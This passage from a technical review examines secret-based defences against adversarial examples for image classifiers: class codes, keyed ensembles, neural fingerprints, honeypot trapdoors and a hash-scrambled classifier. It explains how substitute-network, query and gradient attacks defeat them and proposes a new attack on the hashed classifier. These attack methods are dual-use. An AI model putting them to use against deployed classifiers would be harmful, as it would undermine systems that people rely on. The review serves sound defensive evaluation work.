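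These numbers apply only if the attacker has to guess the whole table at once. If the system shows its raw bits, the attacker can read off most or all of the table by submitting one ordinary picture of each digit, because the network almost always produces the right code for an unaltered image. The defender therefore has to return only a label or a rejection.

A secret class code also differs from an encryption key in a more basic way. Decrypting a message with the wrong key gives gibberish, but changing the code only changes the name of the answer. If the code for a truck is 00100 in one company's table and 11010 in another's, a genuine photograph of a truck produces 00100 on one network and 11010 on the other, and both detectors accept it. If an altered photograph of a ship looks like a truck to both networks, both detectors accept that too, and a longer key would not prevent it. By the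 earlier calculation for the squared loss, a network that gives one class a probability above one half should output that class's whole row of the table, whatever the row is.

An attacker can therefore alter the ship image until a substitute network, trained with ordinary labels or a made-up code, classifies it as a truck with high confidence. An image that fools several substitutes with different random tables is more likely to fool the real detector. HopSkipJump doesn't need a substitute, and can start from a genuine photograph of a truck, which the detector accepts.

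Secrecy could still make all of this harder if a network that learns arbitrary groups of classes relies on different features from an ordinary one. Zhao and colleagues tried to show that the features do differ.

### The overlap test

Part of their evidence is the test with noisy digits, in which the key-based network gave the same label as the baseline on only 1,948 of 10,000 images. They ran the same comparison on 10,000 images of random pixels. Three ordinary networks with other designs matched the baseline's label on 3,763, 4,826 and 5,748 of these images, and the key-based network matched it on none.

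The comparison is uneven because an ordinary network has to label every image, while the key-based network can reject images. Each rejection counts as a disagreement, even when it is a false alarm on a readable digit. The key-based network probably rejected nearly all the random images. That is the right response to an image of nothing, but we can't infer from it how the network would treat a ship that other networks mistake for a truck.

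A fairer test would count agreement only on the images that the key-based network accepted. If it accepted 2,000 noisy digits and agreed with the baseline on 1,948 of them, the two networks would have learned almost the same mapping. If it accepted 9,000 and agreed on only 1,948, the mappings would be very different. Zhao and colleagues don't report how many it accepted. Random noise is also a poor substitute for an attack, since an attacker chooses the direction of the change.

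### Attackers who see only the labels

A more direct test is to attack a coded classifier without looking at its code. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) tests nine defences with black-box attacks. One is the 32-bit, four-network version of Verma and Swami's classifier, which white-box attacks had already broken. The attacker sees only the final label, not the weights, codewords or output bits.

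The attacker discards the labels of some or all of the training images and asks the defended classifier to label them again, then trains a substitute, an ordinary network with ten softmax outputs, on the new labels. Next, the attacker copies each image, shifting every pixel slightly in the direction that most affects the substitute's score for that label, and asks the classifier to label the copies as well. After four rounds of training, the attacker runs standard attacks on the substitute and submits the results to the real classifier. The number of images doubles from one round to the next, so an attacker who starts with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images needs about 400,000 labels.

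Mahmood and colleagues also tried an attacker who can't query the classifier and trains the substitute on the original labels. The table gives the percentage of attacked CIFAR-10 images that didn't fool the classifier. The attack is untargeted MIM, which takes many steps, carries momentum from one step to the next, and did best against an ordinary network.

| Attacker | Ordinary network | 32-bit code | BUZz-8 |
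|---|---|---|---|
| No queries, all training images | 38% | 38% | 89% |
| Queries, 1% of training images | 79% | 93% | 99% |
| Queries, 25% | 60% | 41% | 97% |
| Queries, 50% | 43% | 28% | 95% |
| Queries, 75% | 39% | 23% | 94% |
| Queries, all training images | 26% | 23% | 93% |
| Accuracy with no attack | 93% | 89% | 76% |

The code helped only against an attacker with 500 images. Attackers with a quarter of the training set or more fooled the coded classifier more often than the ordinary one. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, the coded classifier outperformed the ordinary one by only 6.8 percentage points on average over the five attackers with query access.

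The attacker could also target a particular class without knowing its codeword. Given all the CIFAR-10 training images and query access, an attacker using targeted MIM got the chosen class on 33% of images from the coded classifier and 22% from the ordinary network.

This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the code, because the coded classifier consists of four fairly small networks and the ordinary one is a much deeper network. It also doesn't test rejection, because the coded classifier always answers. A rule that accepted only exact codewords would have rejected some of the images that fooled the classifier, but how many is unknown.

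The test without queries also works as the control that Zhao and colleagues left out, though on other image sets. The undefended networks resisted 92.3% of the CIFAR-10 images and 91.4% of the Fashion-MNIST images from an untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack on the substitute. MNIST is easier, so an ordinary network might well have matched the key-based network's 94% to 96% there.

FGSM images transferred much better. The undefended networks resisted only 44.3% of them on CIFAR-10 and 42.9% on Fashion-MNIST, while the key-based network caught at least 96% on MNIST. The code may have helped more against FGSM, but the datasets differ too much for a firm conclusion.

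### Ensembles with a secret key

BUZz did far better than the code. It uses several classifiers, each applying its own fixed, secret transformation to the image, and rejects the image unless they all give it the same label. Under the exact-match rule, a single differing output is also enough for rejection, but the code's outputs come from one set of shared layers, while BUZz's come from separately trained networks.

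BUZz-8 lowers accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from the ordinary network's 93% to 76%. It can score higher on attacked images than on clean ones because a rejection counts as a success only when the image is an attack. A smaller version, BUZz-2, kept 85% accuracy on clean images and resisted 75% of the MIM images from the strongest attacker.

Rejections also deprive the attacker of information, because a rejected image comes back without a label. Mahmood and colleagues had their attacker discard these images instead of learning from them. They leave open whether a substitute model that also learned to predict rejections would produce better attacks. Predicting rejections seems likely to matter, because an attacker needs to know which altered images the detector will accept. Mahmood and van Dijk helped design BUZz, so a test by other researchers would be useful.

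*Defending against adversarial attacks by randomized diversification* (2019) describes another keyed ensemble. A secret key, the same in training and at test time, determines how each of several channels randomises its data. Each channel has its own classifier, and the system combines their probability scores into one answer. *Robustification of deep net classifiers by key based diversified aggregation with pre-filtering* (2019) adds a filter in front of the channels. This defence is meant to resist grey-box and black-box attackers, so it depends on the key staying secret.

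Combining the channels' scores rejects fewer clean images than requiring a unanimous vote, but if an attack fools most of the channels, their scores can outweigh the rest. The natural attack, as it was for BUZz, would be to train a substitute model on the ensemble's combined answers, which the attacker could do without recovering the key.

### Secret fingerprints

Dathathri, Zheng and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples using Neural Fingerprinting*, hide something closer to a class code. A fingerprint consists of a small fixed change to the image, Δx, and the change in the network's output that it should cause, Δy. Each class has its own Δy. The defender draws the fingerprints at random and trains the network so that real images respond as prescribed. To check a new image, the detector adds each Δx in turn and measures how the output moves:

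D = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖ F(x, Δxᵢ) − Δyᵢ,ⱼ ‖

Here N is the number of fingerprints, F(x, Δxᵢ) is the measured change in the output and Δyᵢ,ⱼ is the change prescribed for class j. The detector accepts the image if D is below a threshold for at least one class. A class's list of prescribed changes works like a codeword, but the detector checks it using the classifier's outputs at nearby inputs as well as at the image itself.

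If each of the K numbers in a Δy can only be +1 or −1, an attacker who guesses N fingerprints has on the order of 2ᴺᴷ possibilities to search. With the 30 fingerprints and ten classes used for CIFAR-10, that is 2³⁰⁰.

Dathathri and colleagues tested secrecy more rigorously than Zhao and colleagues did. In one test, the attacker knew the network's weights and the distribution of the fingerprints, but not the fingerprints. The attacker used EOT, drawing new fingerprints from that distribution at each of 50,000 steps. The detector's ranking score was 100% on 100 CIFAR-10 images. It was 99.85% when the attacker knew every Δy and lacked only the Δx values.

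An attacker without the weights did better by training three substitute networks, with fingerprints drawn from the same distribution, and attacking those. Of the resulting images, 45.1% failed to fool the real classifier. On the rest, the detector's ranking score was 94.72%. Anyone with the weights could run the same attack, so the scores near 100% must reflect a weak attack rather than a stronger defence.

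Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, a detector with a score of 94.72%, set to reject 1% of unaltered images, would miss about half of the attacked images that fooled the classifier. Roughly 28% of all the attacker's images would then be misclassified and pass the detector. This is still much better than most defences in this literature achieve, but the result comes from only three substitutes.

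Dathathri and colleagues also argue that query attacks are impractical. They sampled about 125 million random points around 150 test images, and none of the points that fooled the classifier came close to matching the fingerprints. But HopSkipJump can start from a real photograph of another class instead of a random point, and that photograph should match its own class's fingerprints.

An attacker who knows the fingerprints can defeat the detector. Ordinary adaptive attacks left its ranking score at 95% or more, because the two goals of fooling the classifier and matching the fingerprints kept undoing each other. Dathathri and colleagues then designed a loss that constantly rebalances the two, and the score fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, at a perturbation budget of 0.031. The detector therefore depends on keeping the fingerprints secret, but the figure of 2³⁰⁰ applies only to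 an attacker who guesses them. An attacker with the weights might instead search for small changes that move the output in the same way for every image in a class, since training put that pattern into the network.

### Honeypot signatures

*Gotta Catch 'Em All* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2019) describes a defence that uses a secret signature in the opposite way. The defender plants a weakness, called a trapdoor or honeypot, in the network. During training, the defender adds a faint pattern of small squares to some images and labels them as the class they want to protect, so the network learns to associate the pattern with that class.

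An attacker who follows the gradient towards the protected class tends to find this planted shortcut before any natural one. The defender records a signature, which is the average activity of a late layer on images with the pattern. The detector rejects an image if its activity in that layer is too similar to the signature, whereas a detector based on class codes accepts an image only if it matches.

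Shan and colleagues reported that the detector caught at least 94% of the images from six standard attacks while rejecting 5% of unaltered ones. They also tested an attacker who had the network from before the trapdoors were planted. To their surprise, at most 3% of the targeted attacks on that network transferred to the protected one.

However, targeted attacks often transfer poorly even without a defence. In the CIFAR-10 test by Mahmood and colleagues, between 1.6% and 14.7% of targeted attacks transferred to the undefended network when the attacker made no queries. When Shan and colleagues removed the trapdoor from a traffic-sign network and attacked the resulting clean network, their trapdoor detector caught only 7.42% of the images. But these images rarely made the protected network output the attacker's chosen label. Shan and colleagues report no transfer results for an attacker who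 would accept any wrong label.

Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, defeated the basic version of the defense two and a half hours after first looking at the code. Knowing the signature, Carlini combined the classification loss with a penalty for similarity to the signature, which reduced the detector's ranking score to 46%. An improved attack worked on one goal at a time. While the classifier still labeled the image correctly, each step moved the image towards a wrong label, leaving out the part of the step that would affect detection. Once the label was wrong, the steps only reduced the similarity. The ranking score fell to 2%, and the detector caught none of the attacked images at a setting that rejected 10% of normal ones.

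Hiding the trapdoor's signature didn't help, because the defence works by drawing attacks towards the trapdoor, and images from an ordinary attack therefore already produce hidden activity similar to the signature. Carlini ran such an attack on many images, averaged the network's hidden activity on the results, and broke the defence using that average in place of the signature. A class code doesn't leak in this way, because the hidden layers of a key-based network don't reveal it, but an attacker has less need to know the code.

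Shan and colleagues responded by letting the detector compare a random selection of neurons at each check instead of the whole layer, so that the secret keeps changing. On MNIST, an attacker who knew the trapdoor succeeded almost 90% of the time against the full signature and 40% of the time when the detector used a random 5% of the neurons. When Shan and colleagues combined this with several trapdoors per class, the attack that estimates the signature succeeded less than 40% of the time. They present these results as preliminary.

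A later attack broke the randomised version. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, developed Carlini's one-goal-at-a-time method into a general attack and ran it on the honeypot defence with random neuron selection. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 0.01, every targeted attack succeeded when the detector rejected 5% of unaltered images. The original evaluation had reported a 2% success rate at that budget. Even if the detector had rejected half of all unaltered images, 93% of the attacks would have succeeded. Shan and colleagues confirmed that the images evaded their detector.

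These attackers had full knowledge of the defence, so the result doesn't measure how much hiding the signature helps. It does show that choosing neurons at random adds little protection. If an image's activity differs from the signature across the whole layer, it will also differ on almost any sample of neurons, so the attacker doesn't need to predict the sample.

### Attacking every likely secret at once

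*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a continuing cycle in which researchers propose defences that adaptive attacks then break. It concludes that no current defence combines scalability, proven guarantees and practical robustness for deployed systems that handle images as well as text. Newer work on defences that rely on secrets does at least assume a better-informed attacker.

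The detector in *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) relies on a fixed secret string of D bits, which determines how it computes some of the features that it checks. The attacker knows the classifier, the feature extractors and the transformation, and lacks only the string. The attack treats the string as a random draw b with probability

p(b) = (1/|M|) Σₘ Πⱼ Bernoulli(bⱼ; pₘ)

The attacker lists several possible proportions of 1s, treats them as equally likely and assumes that the bits are otherwise independent. The attack then uses this whole range of possible secrets instead of a single guess.

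An attacker who doesn't know the class code can optimise over all possible codes. An ideal key-based network that is confident in a class outputs that class's codeword whichever code table is used, so against such a network this attack is the same as running an ordinary attack until the classifier is confident in the wrong class. Secrecy can therefore protect the detector only where a real key-based network differs from this ideal.

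A fixed secret can also become less effective with use, because the attacker learns a little about what the detector accepts each time it accepts or rejects an image. The bell-curve and counting estimates above don't account for this. Shan and colleagues suggest replacing a trapdoor once an attacker has discovered it. The owner of a key-based network could similarly draw a new table and retrain. A stolen table would then be useless, but an altered image of a ship that the retrained network still classified as a truck would also pass under the new code.

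## Does a secret transformation of the input close the gap?

Because a secret code doesn't stop an image that fools every network, Zhu and colleagues added a second secret at the input. Their pseudorandom classifier scrambles every pixel value with a keyed hash function before the network receives it, so that an attacker can't use gradients to construct a usable image. Few of their attacks succeeded, even when the attacker knew the keys. But those attacks made poor use of the keys, and nobody else seems to have attacked the method.

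### Scrambling the pixels

Secret transformations of the input predate this classifier. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) describes an ordinary classifier that receives its pixels in a secret shuffled order. Zhu and colleagues instead keep each pixel in place and scramble its value.

Zhu and colleagues use SHA-256, a standard hash function that turns any input into 256 bits that look random. They join a secret 128-bit key to each pixel value (one byte, a whole number from 0 to 255), hash the result, and scale the 32 output bytes to numbers between 0 and 1. An MNIST image of 784 pixels becomes 25,088 numbers. Pixel values of 200 and 201 look the same to a person but produce two unrelated lists of 32 numbers. Zhu and colleagues call this step a pseudorandom injection because its output looks random and no two pixel values share an output.

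The program hashes each byte separately with the same key, so the whole transformation is a table with 256 rows and 32 columns. Anyone who has the key can compute the table with 256 hashes.

A network can still learn from scrambled pixels, since equal values always get equal lists and the shapes in the image stay in place. Zhu and colleagues mapped the pixels that most influenced the network's answers and found them mostly on the object. But their first networks were much less accurate than ordinary ones, probably because close pixel values no longer had close codes. Varying the training images and adding a little random noise to the scrambled numbers narrowed the accuracy gap to one they call "tolerable".

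### Five bits, two of them 1

On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet), each class has its own five-bit code with exactly two 1s. The ten classes use all ten such codes, and the other 22 five-bit strings mean "invalid". Zhu and colleagues expect an adversarial example to keep some features of its original class while gaining some of the wrong class, so its bits should match neither class's code.

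The network learns each bit with binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no tasks. The detector rounds each output to 0, 1 or the undecided value 0.5, using the strict cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.9, and adds up the differences between the rounded outputs and each class's string. It picks the class with the smallest total and rejects the image if that total is above a threshold τ. On these three image sets τ is zero, so only an exact match passes.

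The strings are close together. Each shares a 1 with six of the other nine, so to reach most wrong classes, an attacker has to switch one bit off and another on, as in going from 11000 to 10100.

The strict rounding may matter as much as the code. Binary cross-entropy has the same ideal solution as the squared loss, in which each output equals the total probability of the classes that have a 1 in that position. An ideal network then produces a valid string whenever one class has a probability above 0.9. It never produces one when every class is below 0.8. Both 1s in the string require outputs above 0.9, and every other class lacks at least one of those 1s, so the other classes' probabilities must total less than 0.2. An ordinary softmax classifier that rejected answers below about 85% confidence would behave almost identically, but Zhu and colleagues did not include one among their controls.

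They did include one control, a network with an eleventh class for invalid images, trained on pictures of random pixels. It rejected none of the lightly noisy copies of real images they tested it on. Networks with class codes and no hashing rejected a large share of the copies that they didn't label correctly. Code lengths from six to eight bits gave similar results. The eleven-class network was a weak baseline, though, because the random pixels it was trained on look nothing like a photograph with faint noise.

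### Three members and the independence assumption

Ten valid strings out of 32 is a weak test, so Zhu and colleagues combine several pseudorandom classifiers, each with its own key and its own assignment of strings to classes. If member i rejects an altered image with probability pᵢ, they give the detection probability of K members as

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_K)

If an altered image made each member output a random string, each would reject it with probability 22/32, or 68.8%. Three members would all miss it with probability 0.3125³, or 3.1%, so together they would catch 96.9% of such images. The formula doesn't account for whether the members agree. If they must also agree on one class, the chance of a miss falls to 0.03%, because only 10 of the 32,768 combinations of three strings meet that requirement.

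The multiplication is valid only if the members fail independently. If each member catches 80% of altered images, three independent members would together catch 99.2%. But if 10% of the images fool every member and the rest of the failures are independent, three members catch only 89.9%, and adding more members can't raise that above 90%. Some overlap is likely because the members learn from the same training images. Zhu and colleagues tested ensembles of one to five members on images with random noise, and found that larger ones detected more and made fewer mistakes. This is weak support for the formula because an attacker, unlike random noise, can search for an image that fools all the members at once.

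The same arithmetic applies to unaltered images. If each of three members independently rejects 3% of them, the ensemble rejects 8.7%. Zhu and colleagues found that accuracy on unaltered images fell as they added members, which they describe as a trade-off between utility and security. Their false rejection rate was about the same as GAT's. GAT is a detector that has a separate yes-or-no classifier for each class, trained on attacked images.

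### The threshold for 100 classes

For CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, each string has 50 bits, again with two 1s. The classes use 100 of the 1,225 possible strings. Zhu and colleagues raise the threshold τ from 0 to 3 for this dataset, presumably because few good images would match all 50 bits.

Two strings that share a 1 differ in only two places. Among 100 strings chosen at random, about 390 of the 4,950 pairs are that close, so a tolerance of 3 is larger than the distance between many pairs of classes.

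It also means that a member accepts an output of fifty zeros. That output differs from every class's string in exactly two places, which is within the threshold whether the rule is "at most τ" or "less than τ" (the paper gives both). All 100 classes tie, and common software breaks a tie by taking the first class on the list, which would be the same class for every member.

An output of all zeros is quite likely when the network is very uncertain about an image's class. Each bit is 1 for about four classes out of 100, so if an ideal network gave every class a probability of 1%, its outputs would be around 0.04 and would all round to 0. The member would therefore accept an image when it was most uncertain. It would also accept an image to which it gave a 50% probability for each of two classes, because at most four outputs would be 0.5 and the total difference from either class's string would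 be 2 or less.

This assumes that each member applies the threshold to its own 50 bits, as the ensemble's formula implies. If the program joined the outputs of three members and allowed three differences in total, it would reject the zeros, because they would be six places away. Zhu and colleagues report that their ensemble caught every transferred attack on CIFAR-100, which is surprising for such a lenient rule. The ensemble may also reject an image when its members pick different classes, which could explain the result, but the paper doesn't specify how it handles disagreement.

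### Results with the keys hidden and known

The main tests used three members. The table shows some of the error rates, which are the shares of attacked images that the detector accepts with a wrong label. GTSRB is a set of German traffic sign images, and its class codes have eight bits, four of which are 1s.

| Attack | Images | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, transferred from an ordinary network | CIFAR-10 | 2.1% |
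| PGD or Carlini-Wagner, transferred from an ordinary network | GTSRB | 0% |
| Carlini-Wagner, transferred from networks with the same class codes | GTSRB | 2.1% |
| PGD, transferred from networks with the same class codes | GTSRB | 2.0% |
| White-box PGD or Carlini-Wagner, keys unknown | MNIST | 0% |
| White-box Carlini-Wagner, keys known | MNIST | 1.7% |
| White-box Carlini-Wagner, keys unknown | CIFAR-100 | 1.91% |
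| White-box Carlini-Wagner, keys known | CIFAR-100 | 1.95% |

In the transfer tests, the attacker trained a substitute on the same data and with the same design as the undefended network. The detector caught all the resulting images on every dataset except CIFAR-10, where it let through 2.1% of those made with PGD. Most rival detectors let through more, including NIC (5.3%), which learns the normal activity of each layer, and feature squeezing (9.4%), which checks whether the answer changes when the image becomes coarser. One version of GAT let through 0.3%.

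Zhu and colleagues then gave the attacker the lookup tables, so the substitutes learned the same class codes but were trained on unhashed pixels. This raised the error rate on the traffic signs from zero to about 2%. The increase is small, but it came from images made without knowledge of the hash. Hashing doesn't filter such images out, because the detector hashes every input, altered or not. The only protection is that the real members may respond to the image differently from the substitutes. Training the substitutes with random keys as well might reduce that difference.

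HopSkipJump had to change images more to fool the pseudorandom classifier than to fool the other detectors, except on Imagenette, where NIC caught every adversarial example. However, the attack there targeted only the undefended network. Part of the difference may arise because HopSkipJump uses tiny random changes to estimate how to alter an image. When the detector converts the image to bytes, each tiny change either disappears or gives the pixel a completely new list of 32 numbers. That would make the estimates noisy without removing the adversarial examples.

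### The theorem

Zhu and colleagues support the hash step with a theorem about an attacker who works on the scrambled image. The attacker takes the scrambled image y = φ(k, x), where φ is the hash step and k the key, runs a gradient attack on it, and obtains y + δ′. The theorem states that this gives only a negligible advantage in finding an adversarial image x + δ:

Pr[ x̂ = x + δ | Y = y + δ′ ] = Pr[ x̂ = x + δ ] ± negligible

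The proof concerns a single pixel. A pixel has 256 possible values, while a list of 32 bytes has 256³². A randomly chosen list therefore corresponds to a pixel value with probability 2⁻²⁴⁸. Otherwise, no pixel value produces the list, and the proof's conclusion is that the list is independent of the adversarial image.

That conclusion doesn't follow. A list that belongs to no pixel value can still be closer to some rows of the table than to others, and the gradient with respect to it shows which rows would raise the loss. An attacker who knows the key can also easily write out the 256 real lists and search only those, instead of picking lists at random.

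Zhu and colleagues also remark that an approximate inverse is impossible, comparing it to asking for the meaning of "appla" when the dictionary has only "apple". But most readers would guess "apple", and Zhu and colleagues' own attack makes the same kind of guess when it maps each altered list to the nearest real one.

The theorem also does not cover attacks that never enter the scrambled space. HopSkipJump, transfer attacks and other searches among ordinary images start and finish with an image, so they don't need to get back from the scrambled space. The function from image to label still has adversarial examples, and the theorem does not limit how many there are or how hard they are to find this way.

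### Why the attacks with known keys did so little

In the white-box tests, the attacker ran 100 steps of PGD or the Carlini-Wagner attack on the scrambled image, once for each wrong class. The attacker then replaced each altered list of 32 numbers with the nearest list that belonged to a pixel value within the budget. An attacker who did not have the keys followed the same steps with random keys.

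On MNIST, an attacker who knew the keys used PGD to alter about 90% of the scrambled bytes, which changed the network's label for more than 99% of the inputs. But when the attacker mapped the bytes back to pixel values, nearly every pixel returned to its original value, and the detector labelled all the images correctly.

A rough calculation explains this. To turn into a new pixel value, a list has to end up closer to the new row than to the old one. Two random rows differ by about one third in each of the 32 places. If the attack moves every number in exactly the right direction, each has to move by about 0.25 to get past the halfway point. The usual CIFAR-10 budget is 0.031 and the MNIST budget is 0.3. An attack that kept to the image's budget in the scrambled space would thus never change a pixel on CIFAR-10, and would rarely change one on MNIST. (Zhu and colleagues don't specify the limit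 that they used there.)

They recognised that the mapping might be suppressing the attack and tried another that forced a pixel to take a new value whenever its list had changed at all. Almost every pixel then changed, but PGD improved only a little. This isn't surprising either, because a list that has barely moved from its old row is about equally far from all the others, so picking the nearest is close to picking a random pixel value.

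A third attack mapped the image back to real pixel values after every step instead of once at the end. It did about as well as the first attack with PGD but worse with Carlini-Wagner, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to the mapping interfering with convergence. If each step is too short to reach a new row, the mapping undoes it, so 100 steps achieve no more than one.

The CIFAR-100 figures support the same conclusion. An attacker using random keys gives the network meaningless input, so the gradients are useless and the test mostly measures the effect of undirected changes. Using the true keys raised the error rate only from 1.91% to 1.95%. Both rates also appear to include images that the detector would mislabel without any attack, which could account for much of each. If the rate counts each attempt separately, even 1.95% could mean that almost every image fails at least once in its 99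 attempts.

### An attack that stays among real pixels

An attacker who knows the keys could use the gradient differently. For one pixel, the gradient of the attacker's objective is a list g of 32 numbers, one for each scrambled value. For every pixel value b that the budget allows, the attacker can estimate how much the objective would improve:

gain(b) ≈ g · ( φ(k, b) − φ(k, xᵢ) )

where xᵢ is the current pixel value. With a budget of 8/255 there are at most 17 values to compare. The attacker picks the one with the highest gain, and no inverse mapping is necessary.

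In this invented example, each pixel value maps to a list of two scrambled numbers instead of 32. The pixel's current value is 200, which maps to (0.2, 0.9). Value 199 maps to (0.3, 0.1) and value 201 to (0.8, 0.7). The gradient is (1.0, −0.5), so the estimated gain is 0.5 for switching to 199 and 0.7 for switching to 201, and the attacker changes the pixel to 201. The method in the paper would instead take a small step along the gradient, for example to (0.3, 0.85). The nearest list is still the one for 200, so the pixel would not change.

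Attacks on language models choose replacement words in much the same way, since each word is also a row in a table, with no valid values between rows. The estimates are rough because the rows are far apart and the objective may not change linearly between them. An attacker would therefore try many of the most promising changes on the real detector and keep those that helped. Whether this would break the pseudorandom classifier is unknown, but it is a more direct test than any in the paper.

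Hiding the keys would block this calculation for an attacker who has only the network's weights. But that attacker could try to learn a substitute table by adjusting its 8,192 numbers for each member until the stolen network labelled ordinary photographs correctly. The substitute wouldn't have to match the secret table exactly, as long as it made the network respond to images in a similar way.

### The reply on gradient masking

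Zhu and colleagues accept that the hash step works by making gradients useless to an attacker, an approach with a poor record. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on unusable gradients. Using three techniques, they broke six completely and the seventh partly. Zhu and colleagues reply that none of these techniques helps against a pseudorandom classifier.

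The reply is convincing for EOT, because once the key is fixed the hash step has no randomness to average over. For reparameterisation, which restricts the search to points that the defence leaves usable, the reply is that the paper's white-box attacks already do this by mapping lists back to real pixel values. That is true of the third attack, but it uses the nearest list rather than the most useful one.

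Their argument that BPDA would fail rests on one experiment. BPDA needs a smooth approximation of the hash, so they treated the hash as 32 separate functions, each turning a byte into a number, and fitted a polynomial through all 256 points of each. The gradients ranged from 10⁻²⁰⁰ to 10²⁰⁰, which no attack can use.

But a polynomial fitted through 256 scattered points will swing wildly between them, so the explosion comes from the choice of polynomial. Joining neighbouring points with straight lines would give slopes of at most 255, since the output changes by no more than 1 while the pixel changes by 1/255. Those slopes might still be a poor guide, because they show only the effect of moving to the next pixel value up or down. The experiment rules out only one approximation, but the paper concludes from it that BPDA does not apply.

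Defenders have a better argument. The simplest form of BPDA assumes that the transformation leaves the image roughly unchanged, which works against defences that only clean up the image. *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (2020) proposes transformations that deliberately violate this assumption, and hashing violates it thoroughly.

The general form of BPDA needs only a differentiable function that approximates the real step closely enough. Athalye and colleagues used it against thermometer encoding, which also expands each pixel into a list. A ten-level version turns a brightness of 0.33 into 1110000000, with more 1s for brighter pixels. When the encoding was the only defence, the attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at a budget of 0.031. A smooth substitute for thermometer encoding is easy to find because the codes keep the order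 of brightness, which hashing destroys.

However, the attacker could replace a whole member, not just its hash. They could compute gradients through an ordinary network trained with the same class codes, then test every candidate image on the real detector. This would require the two networks to react similarly to small changes, and the 2% of transferred attacks that got through on the traffic signs suggests that they sometimes do.

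### No independent attack so far

Nobody outside the original team seems to have published an attack on the pseudorandom classifier. *From Pixels to Trajectory* (2025), which proposes another detector, cites the classifier's paper, but the citation alone doesn't show that the classifier was tested.

Part of the reason may be practical. The *Publications* list of Yunlong Mao, one of the classifier's designers, links to the paper but not to any code for it, although another entry has a code link. Without the code, an attacker first has to rebuild the ensemble and train it, which takes up to 800 passes through the data for CIFAR-100. The benchmark of AI agents that attack published defences includes only defences with public code, so it would also have left this classifier out.

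Someone who rebuilt the pseudorandom classifier could start with an existing attack. *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) describes a grey-box attack that trains substitute networks on randomly altered inputs to imitate the target, then uses their gradients to craft adversarial examples. It needs the target's raw outputs but not the defence's parameters, and it fooled a CIFAR-10 classifier defended by thermometer encoding. Here, each substitute would take ordinary pixels and learn to predict all the output bits, so the attacker wouldn't have to reverse the hash.

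## Do better codes or robustly trained bits hold up?

The attacks on Verma and Swami's classifier suggest two fixes that need no secret. One is to use a table whose bits are less likely to fail together, and the other is to make each bit harder to flip. Both help, but not enough. In Philippon and Gagné's test on CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation budget, a coded classifier kept 26.4% accuracy under attack without adversarial training (training on attacked images) and 44.2% with it. The best ordinary network trained on attacked images keeps 73.7%.

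Nearly all of these classifiers always give an answer. Their error rates are still upper limits for a detector that uses the same bits but rejects any output that doesn't exactly match a codeword, when both are tested on the same attacked images. If every output bit matches the truck's codeword, the truck also has the highest correlation, so a classifier that picks the best-fitting class also answers "truck". Any image that passes exact matching with a wrong label therefore fools the classifier too.

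### Better tables

Song and colleagues find their table of well-separated codes by simulated annealing, which repeatedly alters a table and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. They also train all the bits together, whereas the traditional method trains each bit separately. They reported good results on several image sets against the leading white-box and black-box attacks of the time.

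Fentham, Parker and Ryan (2023) object in *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery* that Song and colleagues' program trains one network in which only the top layer is separate for each bit, so the bits still share low-level features however different the columns are.

Philippon and Gagné measured how this sharing affects accuracy under attack. They filled their code tables at random, discarding any row too close to an earlier one, and built each classifier in three ways: with most layers shared by groups of four bits, with most layers shared by pairs, and with a separate network for every bit. The table gives each classifier's accuracy, without adversarial training, on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images under their most successful PGD attack at a budget of 0.031.

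| Code length | Closest rows differ in at least | Shared by four bits | Shared by two bits | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 bits | 1.4% | 7.1% | 26.4% |
| 32 | 16 bits | 3.3% | 11.7% | 25.0% |
| 64 | 32 bits | 5.6% | 12.0% | 23.6% |

Quadrupling the distance between rows changed accuracy by less than five points in every case, and with separate networks it lowered accuracy slightly. Using separate networks raised accuracy by 18 to 25 points. Philippon and Gagné attribute the failure of long codes to the columns. In their 16-bit table any two columns differ on at least three of the ten classes, but in the 64-bit table two columns may differ on only one, so the networks that predict them learn nearly the same task.

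There is also a theoretical reason to expect long codes to stop helping. *The Reliability Function of Error-Correcting Output Codes with Noisy Binary Classifiers* models each bit as a correct estimate plus random noise. If the codewords of the right class and a rival differ in d bits, the evidence separating the two classes grows in proportion to d. Independent noise grows only with the square root of d, so a longer code makes mistakes exponentially rarer. But some noise may affect all the bits together. For example, something in the picture that suggests a truck pushes every bit towards the truck's codeword. This noise also grows in proportion to d, so extra bits eventually stop reducing mistakes.

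The paper expresses this as an effective distance, the number of independent bits that would give the same protection. With class-level noise of variance σ_c², the effective distance levels off at 2/σ_c² as the code gets longer, so a variance of 0.2 limits it to 10. The proof covers every possible code table, so a better table cannot remove this limit. The model concerns random noise, not attacks, but an attack that makes a network mistake a ship for a truck deliberately causes a class-level error.

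### Codes learned from data

The code tables so far were fixed before training. *Contrastive ECOC* (Chou and Chen, 2025) learns its table from data instead. It starts with contrastive pretraining, in which a network learns to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same unlabelled image and different outputs for different images. An extra penalty discourages any two output positions from behaving alike. Each class's codeword is then the average output over its labelled images, and the classifier picks the class whose codeword is closest in direction to the network's output.

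They tried three versions. One computes the codewords after pretraining, one keeps updating them as training goes on, and one takes the finished codewords from the second version and trains a new network from scratch to produce them. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Classifier | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 86.3% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Contrastive pretraining alone | 90.1% | 20.0% | 0.1% |
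| Codewords computed after pretraining | 90.1% | 39.8% | 2.4% |
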